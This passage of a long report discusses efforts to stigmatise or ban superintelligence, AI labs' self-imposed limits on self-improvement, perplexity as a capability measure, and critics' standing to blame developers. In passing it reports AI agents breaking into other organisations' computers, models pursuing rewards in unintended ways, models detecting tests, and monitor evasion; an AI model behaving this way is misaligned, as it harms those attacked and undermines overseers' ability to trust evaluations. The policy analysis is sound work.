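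The views behind the 64% were also less firm than the figure suggests. About two-thirds of respondents thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and a similar share thought that human extinction was a good reason not to. People who find a project shameful do not usually weigh its benefits and risks so evenly. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) of 2,519 adults, conducted the same month, also found mixed views about AI in general.

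Respondents who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do were more worried, and 79% of them called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But 52% of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development. The subsample was small, and even more of these workers supported heavy regulation, so some must have agreed with both. Still, they were unusually willing to go ahead, and they are the people whose refusal would matter most.

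### Grace's argument that restraint is ordinary

The case for the campaign predates the statement. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who has surveyed thousands of AI researchers, complained that people who thought AI might kill everyone would rather try to build a perfectly good superintelligence than ask anyone to stop. She argued that, contrary to their assumption, people hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have nearly all avoided cloning humans or editing their genes, without a prior agreement.

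Her examples show that technologies can be slowed despite financial incentives to develop them. They show less about what stigma can do, because regulators who already had power over medicine or nuclear plants did much of the slowing.

Grace also thinks people imagine coordination as something too grand, a treaty that every country signs and is tempted to break. Almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, even people who find them beautiful, because it would now seem weird. People can also enforce a norm that few of them believe in, if they fear being punished for not condemning those who break it. An informal norm against dangerous AI research could spread in the same ways and make it easier to pass laws in one country after another.

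She uses game theory to answer the objection that China or a less careful company would go ahead anyway. Suppose two sides each own ten units, and building a weapon costs one. A side that builds alone takes everything the other has, so each does best to build regardless of what the other does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. A lone builder is then equally likely to win ten units or lose ten, so after paying for the weapon it expects to lose one. If neither builds, neither loses anything. But if one side is already building, the other loses six units on average if it also builds and ten if it holds off. Each side now does best by matching the other's choice.

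The same sums for other probabilities give three situations:

| Chance that building destroys both sides | Best move if the rival builds | Best move if the rival holds off |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Build | Hold off |
| Above 90% | Hold off | Hold off |

The middle row is the game that Bicchieri used to describe a social norm. It has two stable outcomes, and a stigma could in principle move everyone from one to the other. Grace admits that she made up the numbers. The typical AI researcher in her surveys put the chance of human extinction at 5% to 10%, which falls in the top row. But extinction is far worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project, and if it were counted as a loss of 100 units, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%.

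The upper threshold would stay at 90%, because in this game a rival's machine is just as likely to kill you whether or not you build one too. So a side that is sure its rival will continue has a reason to continue even if it thinks the risk is dreadful. The difficulty for the campaign is that persuading people that superintelligence is dangerous is not enough unless they also expect others to stop.

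### Miller's argument that stigma works faster than law

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller went further than Grace. He predicted a moral backlash that could slow AI development more than even draconian regulation by making the work so disgraceful that researchers, investors and suppliers would abandon it.

Miller starts from the premise that two centuries of stories, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*, have primed people to fear artificial minds. Polls mostly support him. The institute cites a March 2025 YouGov survey in which 37% of American adults were concerned that AI could end the human race.

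He then expects job losses, sexual uses and violence from everyday applications of AI to turn this fear into outrage. Some of this has happened. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. Grok's edited photographs of women and children caused the kind of sexual scandal he had in mind, and OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations' computers.

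There is much weaker evidence for the next step, in which people condemn the whole field because of particular abuses. After the Grok scandal, regulators acted against one image tool, and nobody shunned researchers at other companies. People have long used the internet and video games for pornography and violent fantasy, and both industries flourished despite recurring panics.

If the stigma did spread, Miller thinks it would cut AI companies off from talent, money and suppliers. Friends, spouses and landlords would reject AI researchers, who could easily earn a good living elsewhere. Investors would treat AI companies like tobacco firms, and lawyers, banks and cloud providers would refuse their business. This is plausible for people who care what others think of them. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, says perhaps only dozens of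 researchers drive the biggest innovations. If so, stigma among a few hundred people could matter more than stigma among millions of voters.

But companies are also learning to rely less on people. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026. A campaign that works by embarrassing researchers therefore has less influence over companies every year.

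Miller finally argues that stigma makes laws possible. His example is poison gas, which he claims was fairly easy to ban because of the horrors of the First World War. Richard Price's history shows almost the reverse, since the ban came before the weapon and helped make its use disgraceful. A law or treaty against superintelligence might therefore cause stigma as well as result from it, which would weaken Miller's claim that stigma is the faster route.

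### Who would leave, and who would stay

The most awkward objection to stigma comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, whose argument Grace discusses. He warned that criticism will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, leaving reckless ones to build superintelligence first. After staff protests led Google to drop Project Maven, for instance, other contractors carried on with the work. Miller unintentionally supports the objection when he observes that researchers who remain in fields that have endured decades of disapproval, such as behaviour genetics, are unusually thick-skinned.

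Grace doubts that the character of the builders matters so much. She argues that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the decency of the person who turns it on won't change what it does. Her reply works only while the control problem looks hopeless, because driving out careful developers would be a serious loss if they could solve it with more time and effort. Their staff can also object without leaving. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who publicly support a ban on superintelligence while working for companies that might build one.

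Another objection is that AI, unlike mirror bacteria, is too useful to stigmatise. Many people hope it will cure diseases. Miller replies that other fields promised huge benefits before moral condemnation crippled them, and that the extra benefits of superintelligence are speculative. Grace suggests that specialised systems could deliver much of the medical progress, and several signatories of the statement say the same. But companies are improving general models, and a developer cannot easily make a better scientific assistant without also making it better at other things.

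Leading in AI also brings prestige, whereas governments that use poison gas deny doing so. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he was renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence", using the campaigners' term for something nobody should build as a compliment to the whole industry. This does not prove that the campaign will fail, since gentlemen once admired duellists too. But duelling offered a man little besides his peers' respect, which he lost once they began to laugh at him, while an AI company that lost its prestige would still have its products.

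### Writing a ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to turn the stigma into law with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Individuals who violated it could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty." *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, compares these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The hardest part was defining what to ban. Sanders and Casar changed their definition within three weeks, according to the release reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

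| Text | What it would forbid | When the ban could end |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | After scientific consensus and strong public support |
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above a set amount of computing, and research towards superintelligence | When development can proceed without catastrophic risk |
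| Summary of the Act, September 3, 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds humans across "a broad range" of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Never |
| Act as introduced later that month | AI that exceeds humans across "most domains", or could destroy or disempower humanity | Never |

The first version of the Act might have covered a good chatbot, since good chatbots already match most people at a broad range of tasks. The second is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence. But the bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), there are six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. This restricts capability itself, since a company could break the rule by keeping such a model without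 ever releasing it.

One of the traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the sponsors' own press release described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to hack into computers, another of the traits. By the sponsors' own account, the ban would cover systems that companies already have. A court would go by the bill rather than the press release, and might find that today's models don't meet its definition. The sponsors also meant the bill to stop some existing dangers, and Casar said it would do so immediately. But the 64% who support holding back superhuman AI would not necessarily support outlawing models that people use at work.

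Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objected to the bill on the grounds that superintelligence has no technical or legal definition, and that existing laws against fraud and hacking should deal with the actual harm. Those laws would work against a model that commits fraud, but not against a system that could overpower the people enforcing them. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, favours a federal AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause of several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said in RedState's *Sanders' Gift to Beijing* (2026) that China was unlikely to follow if the United States stopped.

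Sanders agreed that a ban would need China, and recalled that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would make such agreements official American policy, but American companies would have to stop before any existed. In the draft treaty, AI governance researchers addressed this problem by proposing a coalition led by the United States and China, which would limit the computing power used to train models and check compliance by tracking specialised chips. This avoids arguments about how intelligent a model is, because inspectors can count chips. However, developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same computing power, so a safe limit may be too loose a year later.

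The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes it as a sign that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policy, even if the bill went nowhere. By November, Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable successors. He hoped some Republicans would support it. The new bill would target a particular activity instead of a vague level of intelligence. But the original bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it, so the sponsors would still have to decide how much help from AI is too much.

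### The companies' own warnings as evidence

Campaigners have also tried to shame developers with their own words. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, and says that none of the three took meaningful steps to keep those promises. That was too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some of its training after the Hugging Face breach.

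On November 12, 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits took this tactic to court in San Francisco, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

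The warnings are awkward evidence for the companies, which can hardly call the danger absurd after describing it themselves. But the executives were mostly warning about future systems, and the plaintiffs want a judge to stop work now. An executive can also believe that AI is dangerous and that a careful company should build it before a careless one does. That argument may be self-serving, but making it doesn't admit wrongdoing. If the suit succeeds, other executives may decide to keep quiet about the risks, and the public would then learn less from the people who know most about them.

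### Looking for the stigma

If building superintelligence had become shameful, recruits would demand more money or go elsewhere, investors would back away and executives would avoid the subject. There is little evidence on recruitment. Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure researchers from rivals, but that was before the statement came out. Companies sometimes pay extra for disreputable work, but Meta was competing for a few top researchers who already worked in AI, so the bonuses look more like a sign of status than compensation for disgrace. No AI researcher seems to have been disgraced the way He Jiankui was.

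Investors do not seem embarrassed either, nor deterred by Anthropic's worries about its own product. In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* expected the company's share offering to be one of the largest in history. That same month, Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The article notes that a market leader has an obvious interest in its competitors slowing down, but judges Anthropic's leaders sincere.

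Executives' statements have changed more. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Elon Musk saying he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Some companies have since proposed limits of their own. The executives are expressing the conditional preferences that Bicchieri looks for in a social norm, so the campaign may have more to build on than the companies' behaviour suggests. But each executive is waiting for the others, and a company can state such a preference for years without giving anything up.

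Google's leaders, however, have described pursuing the recursive self-improvement (RSI) that Casar wanted to ban. *2027*, a blog post by The Random Archivist, quotes the Google co-founder Sergey Brin saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two weeks later, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented it to investors as good news, saying on an earnings call that he expected it to speed up Google's work over the next year.

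## AI that builds its successor: the limits labs set for themselves

While Google's leaders were presenting self-improvement to investors as good news, Anthropic and OpenAI were proposing limits on it. AI companies already practise a partial form, in which models write code and run experiments for the people building the next model. In full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor without human involvement. Nobody can do that yet, and Dario Amodei considers it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were writing limits that would bind themselves, whereas Sanders and Casar wanted to impose one on the industry from outside.

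### What 1,171 employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. They did not suggest a speed, promise to do anything themselves, or ask any company to slow down. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, because there is currently no means of slowing every developer at once, and each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

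The "employees" who signed the statement included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, who presumably had some say in how fast their own companies went. The Google employees who objected to Project Maven, by contrast, were petitioning their bosses. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, explained why the signatories didn't just slow down: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. He hoped they would start designing a way to do so before the government got involved.

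Schulman's reason fits Bicchieri's account, in which norms rest on what people expect of each other. After July, a researcher at one company could see that many people at rival companies shared the worry, but the statement gave that researcher no reason to expect any rival to act on that worry.

### Recruits and the race to the top

Amodei went further in September. When people first called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

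Amodei still opposes a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never says whether he would want a pause that applied to everyone, including China. His answer would show whether he objects to any pause or only to a unilateral one.

Amodei's alternative depends partly on companies imitating each other, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people join partly because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice decided their choice. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

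The only evidence for this is his own experience, but companies do sometimes copy each other in public. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with offices, badges and company laptops who would check whether it kept its safety promises. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Recruits could have had little to do with his decision, since he was replying to an essay that was only days old. Mowshowitz adds that the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because of the need to protect trade secrets.

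Mowshowitz also worries that Anthropic job candidates will praise whatever practices make them look like a good fit, misleading rivals about what recruits care about. This is a small problem, and he admits that the effects are usually good. He is more troubled by the race itself, because leading lets Anthropic set the strongest example but also pushes everyone else to build faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension, and says that setting an example also works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead, especially as he thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate".

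Hiring can probably spread a norm of thorough testing better than a norm of declining to build the next model. Recruits may reward a company for testing, but few will reward it for not building the model they applied to work on, and people who think nobody should build it mostly don't apply. Reuters reported in September that insiders described laboratories celebrating the people who build models more than those who urge caution. If they are right, researchers who go too fast are unlikely to lose the respect of the colleagues whose opinion matters most to them.

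### Fourteen days, or ninety

On November 30 Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a wider limit on the pace of frontier AI. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes the speed limit as a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. For the wider limit, Amodei considered capping the computing power that companies use to develop new capabilities, but he preferred to bar them from training or deploying models past a certain capability level without adequate safeguards.

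Anthropic set itself a shorter wait of 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and fix over 18,000 security issues, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research runs continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

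Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. The wait does little while people still do much of the work. If a new generation of models takes six months to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8%, and probably by less because older models can continue the research. The wait would start to matter if machines could build a successor in days. If each model had to build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26.

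In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI calls the proposed waits "too fast" and objects that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. That is true of the waiting period, which would limit an explosion but allow a great deal of acceleration before one. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise an objection that is harder to answer. They argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model poses, so companies might continue as before "with a stamp of approval". A wait gives people time to study a new model, but it helps only if they can recognise a dangerous one and the company would then hold it back.

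The line between partial and full self-improvement is also unclear. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021 to 2025, and that Claude writes most of it. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If full self-improvement means that no human takes part, a company could avoid it by having one engineer approve each step. A rule that only forbade removing the last human would therefore permit nearly everything that worries Amodei. His waiting period is better here because it applies however many people are involved. But someone still has to decide which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as safety work, and in Anthropic's trial the company decides both.

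### Measuring how clever a model is

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and they want companies to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. They write that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

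This comes closer to a capability rule than anything else a frontier developer has proposed, since it would limit how intelligent a model can be even if the model behaves perfectly. Altman and Brockman then soften it by letting the limits rise as people become more confident in the safeguards and as human abilities grow, so a developer with good enough safeguards could eventually continue. They do not say where the first limit should be. According to UA.News, they also do not say what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

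To compare models, they would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads three words and had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before seeing each one. The product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Here it is 2 bits per word for the first model and 1 bit for the second, so the second could be used to store the same text in half the space.

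In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from its ability to compress text, and that other methods mostly harness it. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures over time, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) responded "in kind" with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

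Companies can't simply compare the two sets of figures. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into pieces. If one model predicts a whole word with a probability of 1/4, and another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2, they predict the word equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 4 per piece and the second has a perplexity of 2.

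Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the more serious objection that perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. A lower loss means better prediction, and the scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

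| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. OpenAI's own graph supports Kaplan. As Mowshowitz notes, it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

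Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss alone would be easy to game and would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue rewards in unintended ways. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that he cited Anthropic's automated misalignment score, which fell from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. He cautioned that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which makes such scores harder to trust.

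The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI never proposed to use perplexity alone. Kaplan also concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, so perplexity tracks something relevant to OpenAI's first threshold, whether people can monitor the model. He would add capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. That last measure is the closest to what both companies say they fear, but outsiders could not calculate it without the companies' internal records.

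### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them, usually to keep competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to achieve it. In June 2026, after Anthropic first called for the option of a slowdown, he wrote that it wanted the government "to save us from... you", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

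In September, the Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quoted Sacks's answer to Amodei's call to pace the frontier, "go ahead." Sacks argued that OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier, so they could slow it down without anyone's permission. He said this would also be good business after the Hugging Face attack, since customers want reliable products and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to enormous claims. If they insisted on their preferred regulation first, he would conclude that regulation was their goal.

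The companies partly passed this test. OpenAI paused some training later that month, and Anthropic delayed its next model. Altman had already said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei thought some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. That seems right for agreements between rivals to limit what they build, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic waits 14 days when it thinks the law should require at least 60. Competition might be the reason, since rivals can catch up if only Anthropic has to wait.

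Whether the proposed rules would protect Anthropic from competition depends on the rule. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objects that rules designed for laboratories with large legal teams would let those companies shut out newcomers. Mandatory audits might do that if they applied to small firms. The waiting period would constrain leading companies more than those behind them, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it would be a poor way for a firm to entrench its lead.

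The better evidence for Sacks is Anthropic's lobbying. Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI agreed with much of Amodei's essay, but pointed out that the company had so far promoted only one federal bill. The draft bill would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block models only if they posed an imminent danger of catastrophe. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in Anthropic's defense that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas the debate over AI rules is public. Amodei's essays are part of that public debate, but the draft bill became public only because someone leaked it in October.

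One of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise the draft, and in November Amodei opposed both broad limits on state laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. As a test, Bullock proposed that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. That may happen soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, to be more willing to legislate. The White House may still oppose them.

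### Releases continue

Ten days after the first pacing essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9, ten days before the company's shares began trading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues from these dates that the products that bring in money arrived on schedule, and that only a training run outsiders can't see was late. The newsletter also notes that a document Anthropic filed on October 26 for its share sale lists the delay among the risks to investors. Because a false statement there could have legal consequences, the newsletter accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The shares rose by 7% or 8% on the morning of the announcement, though a stock index was also adding the company that day.

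Amodei had said in September that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so these releases did not break that commitment. By late November Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Still, it is difficult to tell whether Anthropic slowed down or released the same models it would have released anyway.

Google gave inconsistent accounts of whether recursive self-improvement had begun. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and DeepMind credited its latest gains to computing power and investment. Yet Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that there were "early signs of recursive self-improvement",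 and in an interview published on November 29 Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, called it a major factor in recent gains. They may have been using the term differently. But if a company can in good faith both affirm and deny that it is happening, a rule against it needs a better definition than anyone has yet supplied. Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker.

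### Whether it is a norm yet

Most of the people judging what is legitimate are the developers' own leaders and staff. Their stated rule against full self-improvement prohibits something no company can do, so they have given up nothing so far. The rule Anthropic actually follows, the 14-day wait, restricts the use of a new model. It still allows the company to have a model that can do AI research, which the Sanders-Casar bill would prohibit.

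Neither rule carries a penalty. Behaviour has changed somewhat, with Anthropic postponing a large training run and both companies publishing figures they had kept secret. But a company about to sell shares also had reason to protect its models from theft, and OpenAI had its own security failures to fix. The published loss figures are better evidence of a norm, because Kaplan explicitly responded to OpenAI's example and no law or customer required him to.

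Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. If that is literally true, only a law or some other penalty would hold them back. But their leaders' statements suggest that each would slow down if the others did, in which case they mainly lack reliable information about their rivals. Altman and Brockman complain of making costly safety decisions without knowing whether other companies keep to comparable standards. Amodei seems less hopeful and says that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. For now, some of the people involved share a norm about what companies should say, and companies have taken a few costly actions that might become a norm if rivals copy them.

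### What a company would lose by breaking it

If Anthropic used a new model for capability research on the third day, it would not break any law requiring a wait. Amodei calls the trial an experiment, and Business Standard describes it as one company's measure, with no agreed method for judging when a model is safe to help train its successor. The company could lose employees who joined because of such promises, and Amodei's account of hiring suggests they would tell its rivals why. Using the model early would also give Sacks and Bullock a very good example. The wait would become legally binding if Anthropic wrote it into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, because the company must follow that framework.

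Google has made no such promise. The first developer to achieve full self-improvement might also gain a lead worth far more than its reputation among competitors, provided it kept control of the result.

Somebody would also have to notice the breach. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI says that companies run models internally that have not necessarily gone through much safety testing. Chan had just written a paper on self-improvement with Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, so he was not hostile to the companies. Apart from a company's own staff, embedded evaluators are the people most likely to see a new model put to work too early, and the company decides what they can see.

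## Who has the standing to call a developer irresponsible

If a company breaks its promises about safety, the person who notices will probably be an employee, a rival, an evaluator it pays or an official whose department buys its products. All of them have something to gain or lose by speaking up. The harm their judgement does to the company may not reflect how fair it is. Philosophers say that someone who isn't entitled to make an accusation lacks the standing to blame, even if the accusation is true.

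### "Look who's talking"

In 2003 Israel's ambassador to Britain told BBC radio that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen's essay on who may condemn terrorists, begins with this remark. Cohen asked whether the ambassador was the right person to make it, which is a separate question from whether it was true.

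Cohen noticed that people answer accusations by denying the act, by defending or excusing it, or by challenging the accuser. One kind of challenge is "look who's talking". In his example, Shapiro scolds Goldstein for missing a night at the club, and Goldstein points out that Shapiro missed two the week before. Another challenge is "you're involved in it yourself", which applies to anyone who shares responsibility for the act they condemn. For example, a Nazi officer cannot condemn a subordinate for obeying an order the officer gave, although everybody else can.

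Goldstein's reply weakens Shapiro's right to complain, but it doesn't clear Goldstein, who did miss the club. R. Jay Wallace (2010), in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons*, argues that everyone has an interest in being protected from other people's blame, and earns that protection by behaving well. A hypocrite behaves badly but keeps the protection for himself and denies it to others, as if he mattered more than they do. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends this kind of explanation against recent objections. Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, instead argues that hypocrites and accomplices lose their standing to blame only when their conduct shows that they aren't really committed to the values they invoke.

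A referee for Todd's paper doubted that standing matters at all, and thought a hypocrite's only fault was failing to blame himself. Todd responds with the example of a colleague who never replies to emails on time and never feels bad about it. He is already annoying, and he becomes even more annoying when he scolds you for one late reply. Most people would share that irritation, but it doesn't show that they should ignore the complaint. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI developer mainly needs to know whether a complaint against it is true.

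Standing is also different from evidence. A reply to Cohen that borrows his title, *Casting the first stone*, argues that Cohen had no standing because his condemnation of Israel was ungrounded and came from anger. Todd would call ungrounded blame a separate fault. A critic who accuses a company based on a rumour can fix this by finding proof, but proof doesn't give a hypocrite standing to blame.

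### Rivals, former employees, campaigners and customers

When Samuel Marks criticised xAI over Grok 4, he admitted that Anthropic, his employer, had faults, as Wallace would ask. Boaz Barak at least disclosed that he worked for a competitor. Todd's test is harder to pass, because an employee who admits his company's lapses year after year and goes on helping with them does not look committed to the standard he cites.

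Former employees can be accused of involvement in what they criticize. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI for seven years, left in October 2024 and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that argues for outside audits of AI companies. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he complains that the companies "write their own rules", which OpenAI did while he worked there. But Isserow and Klein point out that a mismatch between words and past deeds isn't enough for hypocrisy, since people change their minds. On Todd's view, leaving the company to argue for audits is evidence of commitment.

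Many former employees still own shares in the companies they left. This makes their criticism more believable, because they are speaking against their own interest, but it also gives them a reason to be lenient if they become the company's auditors.

Campaigners are seldom hypocrites when they criticize AI developers, because they don't build AI themselves. People sometimes tell a critic to mind his own business, but that reply is weak when the technology might endanger the critic's life. But some campaigners want the companies to stop entirely. David Krueger, who refused to celebrate OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, may be right to object, but he would be an odd choice to judge which developer is the most careful.

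Cohen's examples of involvement include asking for the act and supplying the means. Governments that buy AI do both. The Pentagon gave xAI a contract in the same month that Grok praised Hitler, so it is badly placed to criticize the company for carelessness. But a government can lose its standing to criticize a developer and keep its authority to regulate it, because the people whom a regulation protects did not sign the contract. Legal philosophers face a harder version of this problem in criminal law, where they ask whether a state may punish crimes it helped cause.

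### The AI Safety Index

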